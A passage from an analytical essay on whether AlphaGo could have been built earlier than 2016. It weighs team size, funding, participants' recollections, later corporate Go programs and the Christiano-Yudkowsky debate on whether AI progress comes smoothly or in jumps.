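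The objection is weakest for move prediction, where the decisive experiment took little compute. On Epoch's trend, the Edinburgh network's four days of training would have taken about 12 days in 2010 and 22 in 2008 on a graphics card of the same price. A graduate student could have tried and failed many times at that speed, though the image-recognition result that made large networks look promising did not come until 2012.

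## Teams, money and what the participants say

Finding AlphaGo's design in 2008 would probably have taken a company's budget, and no company was offering one for Go at the time. According to the investment explanation, this is the main reason AlphaGo didn't arrive until 2016. Testing that explanation requires finding out how much more DeepMind invested in Go than anyone before it, and whether money made the same difference for other organisations.

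### The size of the teams

Brundage put AlphaGo's team at 15 to 20 people in March 2016, counting those who designed the system. Hurley, who interviewed two team members in 2025, reports a core team of about 12 at its largest, made up of engineers, researchers, Go players and hardware specialists. The AlphaGo paper lists twenty authors, but this is an even looser count because it includes Demis Hassabis, who was running the whole company.

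Earlier Go programs came from much smaller groups. Rémi Coulom wrote Crazy Stone alone. Yoji Ojima wrote Zen, and Hideki Kato ran it on a cluster of computers. Pachi began as a master's thesis by Petr Baudiš. MoGo and Fuego came from university groups whose members also had to teach, study or publish on other subjects. By Brundage's count, even Facebook had only one or two people working on darkforest.

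Headcounts exaggerate the difference in labour, though. If two people at DeepMind worked on Go from the middle of 2013, four from the middle of 2014 and fifteen from January to October 2015, the team put in about 17 person-years before the match with Fan Hui. Two people working full time on Zen from 2009 to late 2015 would have put in about 13. Ojima and Kato probably spent less than that, but Go programmers as a whole may well have spent more time on Go than DeepMind did.

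But they spent it on separate, competing programs, and many of them had to write their own search, rollouts and testing tools. DeepMind's people worked on one program and could specialise. Hurley describes whiteboard sessions where the team proposed a change, such as a network that used the board's symmetries, then ran it and recorded the score on an internal leaderboard. With hundreds of GPUs for testing, they could also find out within hours whether a change had helped.

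AlphaGo was expensive for a computer Go project, but the amount was small for Google. If each person-year cost $250,000, salaries came to a little over $4 million. Buying 400 GPUs at about $5,000 each would have added $2 million. The true total could easily be two or three times as high, but that would still be far less than the £400 million or so that Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind.

Brundage concluded that people should judge an AI result against the effort behind it. He considered Crazy Stone and distributed AlphaGo separate states of the art, one for a small team with a modest computer and the other for more than a dozen excellent researchers with a huge one. Small teams had set the trend that AlphaGo seemed to break. He thought the project was closer in effort to IBM's Deep Blue than to any earlier computer Go project.

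### How DeepMind came to work on Go

Hassabis had been thinking about the problem since the 1990s, when he discussed AI and Go with David Silver, a fellow student at Cambridge, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026). Silver later worked on MoGo and wrote a doctoral thesis on learning and search in Go. Hassabis made computer games, earned a doctorate in neuroscience and co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

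The new company started with Atari video games instead. Its program took months to win a single point at Pong, and Hassabis recalls that nobody knew whether the approach would work. "We might have been 20 years too early," he told the magazine. DeepMind turned to Go once its programs had learned to play the Atari games. Hurley, citing Google, says the Go project began in 2013 with Silver and Aja Huang. Huang had written Erica, the program that won the full-board event at the 2010 Computer Olympiad.

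A second group at Google reached Go by a different route. Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on both the small Go network of 2008 and the image-recognition network of 2012, was at Google Brain, the company's other AI laboratory. He persuaded Chris Maddison, a student in Toronto, to join him as an intern in the summer of 2014. Maddison described Sutskever's argument in a New Scientist interview, which TrustMeBro's *How an intern helped build the AI that shook the world* (2026) retells in altered wording:

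1. A strong player can look at a Go board and pick a good move in about half a second.
2. In that time, the brain's visual system can process the image roughly once.
3. Image-recognition results had shown that deep networks could imitate judgements that take the brain a single pass.
4. So a deep network should be able to learn to pick good moves.

The third step was not available before 2012, so a sponsor who heard the argument in 2008 would have had good reason to doubt it. The argument also gave reason to expect only a good policy network. Professionals take longer than half a second per move in serious games, and AlphaGo's policy network played at amateur level without search.

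Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, which put both groups inside one company. *1843* magazine's account of the deal, *DeepMind and Google*, lists cash flow and computing power among the benefits DeepMind expected. Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and Silver then wrote the December 2014 move-prediction paper together. Without the purchase, DeepMind might have had to train that network without Google's 50 GPUs, and perhaps without Sutskever's experience of training large networks.

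The team seems to have grown mainly after that result. In February 2016 Maddison told Haikara (*Google DeepMind's AlphaGo*, 2016) that a small-scale project had become "industrial-scale" within two years. The order of events suggests that DeepMind committed more people because a four-person study had worked. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui ten months after the network was published.

Much of the AlphaGo team's expertise in Go predated the project, so the project's money did not have to pay for developing it. Silver and Huang had spent years on MCTS programs. Thore Graepel, also on the team, had co-written the 2006 study of stored patterns. Brundage disputes Hassabis's emphasis on how general AlphaGo's methods were, arguing that this knowledge of Go shaped its design. A company could have tried to hire several of the same people in 2008. Graepel was already working for a rich company, Microsoft, when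 he published the pattern study, but Microsoft didn't turn it into a large Go project.

### Recollections by the winners

The participants don't quite agree on how long the work took. Google dates the start to 2013. Silver told Hurley that the team spent about two years on AlphaGo before the Lee Sedol match, and Maddison gave Haikara the same figure in 2016, soon after the match. According to Asia Today's *알파고 10년, 바둑과 AI시대를 바꾼 시간* (2026), Hassabis said at an anniversary event in Seoul in April 2026 that building AlphaGo and teaching it Go had taken a very long time. These statements can all be true if they count from different starting points, such as the first experiments or the first full-time team. Two years is the best-supported figure for the main effort, because Maddison gave it when the events were recent.

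The project's short length is ambiguous evidence about whether AlphaGo could have arrived earlier. If a dozen people needed only two years, a determined sponsor might have got the same result sooner. But a team would also finish quickly if it started just after the last thing it needed became available.

The anniversary interviews tend to make the result sound more surprising than the record suggests. In a podcast quoted in ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* (2026), Graepel says "nobody was expecting it to be solved any time soon", although several researchers had been. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), a post marking the tenth anniversary, Hassabis writes that AlphaGo came a decade before many experts thought possible. He credits the combination of deep networks, search and reinforcement learning, which he says DeepMind pioneered. He gives no figures for staff or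 cost, but a company celebrating its research has an obvious reason to discuss methods rather than budgets, so the omission is weak evidence that money didn't matter.

Other remarks suggest the opposite. In the 2017 documentary about the match, one of DeepMind's engineers calls AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean basically agrees. But a program that is simple to describe can still take a lot of work to find. Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the team, told Hurley that work on that scale takes focus and dedication and that "you just do whatever it takes".

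This kind of testimony is good evidence about who started the project and which arguments persuaded them, particularly where statements from 2016 match later ones. It is poor evidence about whether a well-funded team could have succeeded earlier, because nobody at DeepMind saw one try in 2008. If another company had spent millions on Go and failed, its engineers probably wouldn't be giving interviews about it.

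DeepMind's internal leaderboard would be more useful than any of these recollections. If AlphaGo's strength jumped when the team added the value network and stayed flat while it added staff, that would favour the explanation based on ideas, whereas a steady rise as people and GPUs arrived would favour the one based on investment. The leaderboard would also answer Issawiki's question about how good the second-best design was.

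### Earlier money

People had offered money for computer Go long before 2010. The Ing Foundation's largest prize was 40 million Taiwan dollars, well over a million US dollars, for a program that could win without a handicap. Nobody came close before the offer expired in 2000. Chen Zhixing, a retired chemistry professor, wrote HandTalk, the strongest entrant of the mid-1990s.

The Ing prize is a weak test of the investment explanation because it offered money only after success, so it couldn't fund a team or its computers beforehand. A company that gave itself a 5% chance of winning $1.4 million would have valued the attempt at $70,000, less than the cost of employing a programmer for a year. So the prize attracted enthusiasts who would probably have written Go programs anyway.

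Japan's government paid researchers in advance through its Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 into the early 1990s and tried to build computers for logical reasoning at a cost of roughly $400 million. Go was one of the project's test problems and received only a small part of the budget. The researchers wrote a program called GOG, short for Go Generation, that tried to model how a human player makes decisions. Like every other Go program of its time, it played far below the level of strong amateurs.

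Judging by these two efforts, it is very unlikely that a well-funded team could have beaten a professional in the 1990s, before MCTS. Both ended before 2006, so they don't show what the same money would have achieved in 2008 or 2012.

In those later years, the closest thing to a large investment was computer time. MoGo's programmers could use part of a supercomputer for a match in 2008, but not for the months they would have needed to test new designs. Go programs also made little money. Publishers sold Crazy Stone and Zen to amateurs, but that market could hardly support a dozen researchers.

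Companies may have had good reason not to invest earlier. Brundage suggests that a project like AlphaGo perhaps only began to make sense around 2016, given progress in hardware, neural networks and MCTS. If he is right, the lack of earlier investment was partly a result of slow chips and missing methods, and shouldn't count as a separate cause.

### Companies that followed

Facebook was working on Go before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in January 2016 that his company's program, darkforest, had taken about six months. In that time, one or two people with a deep policy network and dozens of GPUs reached the KGS rank that Zen had taken years to reach. The deep network evidently replaced a lot of labour. But Facebook had as much access to money as DeepMind did and still assigned almost nobody to the work, so we can't tell from darkforest what a full team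 would have managed without DeepMind's methods.

The first large sponsor after the AlphaGo paper was Dwango, a Japanese media company. On 1 March 2016, about a month after the paper was published, Dwango announced that it would back Zen's developers, together with researchers from the University of Tokyo, in an attempt to match AlphaGo. The new program, DeepZenGo, played Chikun Cho without a handicap in November 2016 and lost two games to one. Cho had beaten Crazy Stone in March 2015 while giving it a three-stone handicap. In March 2017 DeepZenGo played three leading professionals in Osaka, losing to Park Junghwan of South Korea and Mi Yuting of China but beating Yuta Iyama of Japan.

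Tencent, a Chinese internet company, started working on Go in 2016 with no established program. A year later its program, Fine Art, won the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Tokyo, and DeepZenGo came second. In January 2018 Fine Art gave Ke Jie a two-stone handicap and won. Ke had been the world's top-ranked player when he lost to AlphaGo.

| Date | Program | Event | Time since the AlphaGo paper |
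|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | DeepZenGo | lost 1–2 to Chikun Cho, no handicap | 10 months |
| March 2017 | Fine Art | won the UEC Cup, ahead of DeepZenGo | 14 months |
| January 2018 | Fine Art | beat Ke Jie, who received two stones | 24 months |

Zen is the best comparison because its main programmer, Ojima, stayed the same. He had worked on the program for years, but its results hardly changed between 2012 and 2015. Within about two years, it then went from 5 dan to winning an even game against a former champion. The improvement began with an experimental version in January 2016, before Dwango became the sponsor. After that, the published method and Dwango's computers became available at almost the same time, so the match results don't show how much each contributed.

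Fine Art, built by newcomers at Tencent, beat a program that its developers had tuned for eight years. Both teams had read the same paper. The result suggests that years of experience with a particular Go program had lost much of their value.

The followers also knew that the project would work, which nobody could have known in 2008, whatever their budget. Dwango and Tencent were paying to reproduce a result that DeepMind had paid to find by experiment. The rush of companies after publication is consistent with a lack of investment having been the obstacle, but it would also have happened if only the idea had been missing. Groups that had the published method but little money are more informative. A university team in Taiwan, for example, rebuilt AlphaGo's value network on four graphics cards. After publication, at least, a large budget mostly bought speed and extra strength.

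### Would any neglected problem have jumped?

Low earlier investment can also explain why AlphaGo was so far ahead of other programs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in a September 2021 discussion about whether AI progress will be smooth or abrupt (published under the names of Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky). Fast progress in Go was possible, he wrote, because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". He added that even the first version of AlphaGo had involved much more engineering effort than any previous attempt, so its win wasn't surprising.

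Christiano reasoned that when few people work on a problem, many useful improvements remain undiscovered. A large team can then make dozens of them within a year or two, which outsiders see as a jump. In a valuable industry with many competitors, somebody usually makes each improvement as soon as it is worthwhile, so progress looks steadier. He therefore didn't think Go was a good guide to heavily funded technologies.

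According to Brundage, game-AI experts thought a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress in Go. They apparently held this view before AlphaGo, but they met in about early 2015, when Google's move-prediction paper was already public. They may have been reacting to that paper, so their view supports the investment explanation more strongly for 2015 than for 2008.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, arguing the other side, doubted that investors reliably notice opportunities in any field. His example was the stock market's late reaction to the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company he had been reading about for weeks. Financial markets have far more participants than AI and are much easier to enter. If even they react late, he argued, nobody should count on well-timed investment to keep technological progress smooth.

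He also questioned Christiano's use of stones to measure progress, since someone looking back can always search for a scale on which events look predictable. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed Elo difference. He estimated that programs had previously gained about 200 Elo points per year. By DeepMind's figures, its strongest later program was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate but took about five. After allowing for hardware and inflated ratings, he concluded that progress was roughly ten years ahead of schedule, up from his initial estimate of five or six, but he kept his explanation for the jump.

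In an exchange from the same month (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky raised a problem that fits the history of Go better. He wrote that a slightly weaker version of a technology often exists earlier, but its results don't persuade a board to invest $100 million. Sutskever's 2008 network used the same basic approach as the 2014 network, but it persuaded nobody to pay for a bigger one. On this view, low investment doesn't explain the wait by itself, because investors were waiting for a convincing result.

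Yudkowsky also suggested that money might not have been enough for another team. His example was AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which shocked its field in 2020 by combining many ideas that were probably already in earlier work. He attributed this to a skill that only DeepMind had at building complicated systems "without a prior example". Many research groups had worked on protein structure for decades, so AlphaFold 2 counts against the view that jumps happen only in neglected fields. Christiano's side could answer that each of those groups was small, as the Go teams were. The success of Dwango and Tencent doesn't settle whether money would have been enough for another team, because both had AlphaGo as an example.

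Whether Go was neglected also depends on what counts as investment in it. Very few people were paid to write Go programs, but by 2014 large companies were spending heavily on deep networks for images and speech, and chip makers were improving the GPUs that trained them. AlphaGo's developers used the results without having to fund that work themselves. A sponsor who hired fifteen people to work on Go in 2013 could have done the same, but in 2008 the team would have had to develop much of the technology first.
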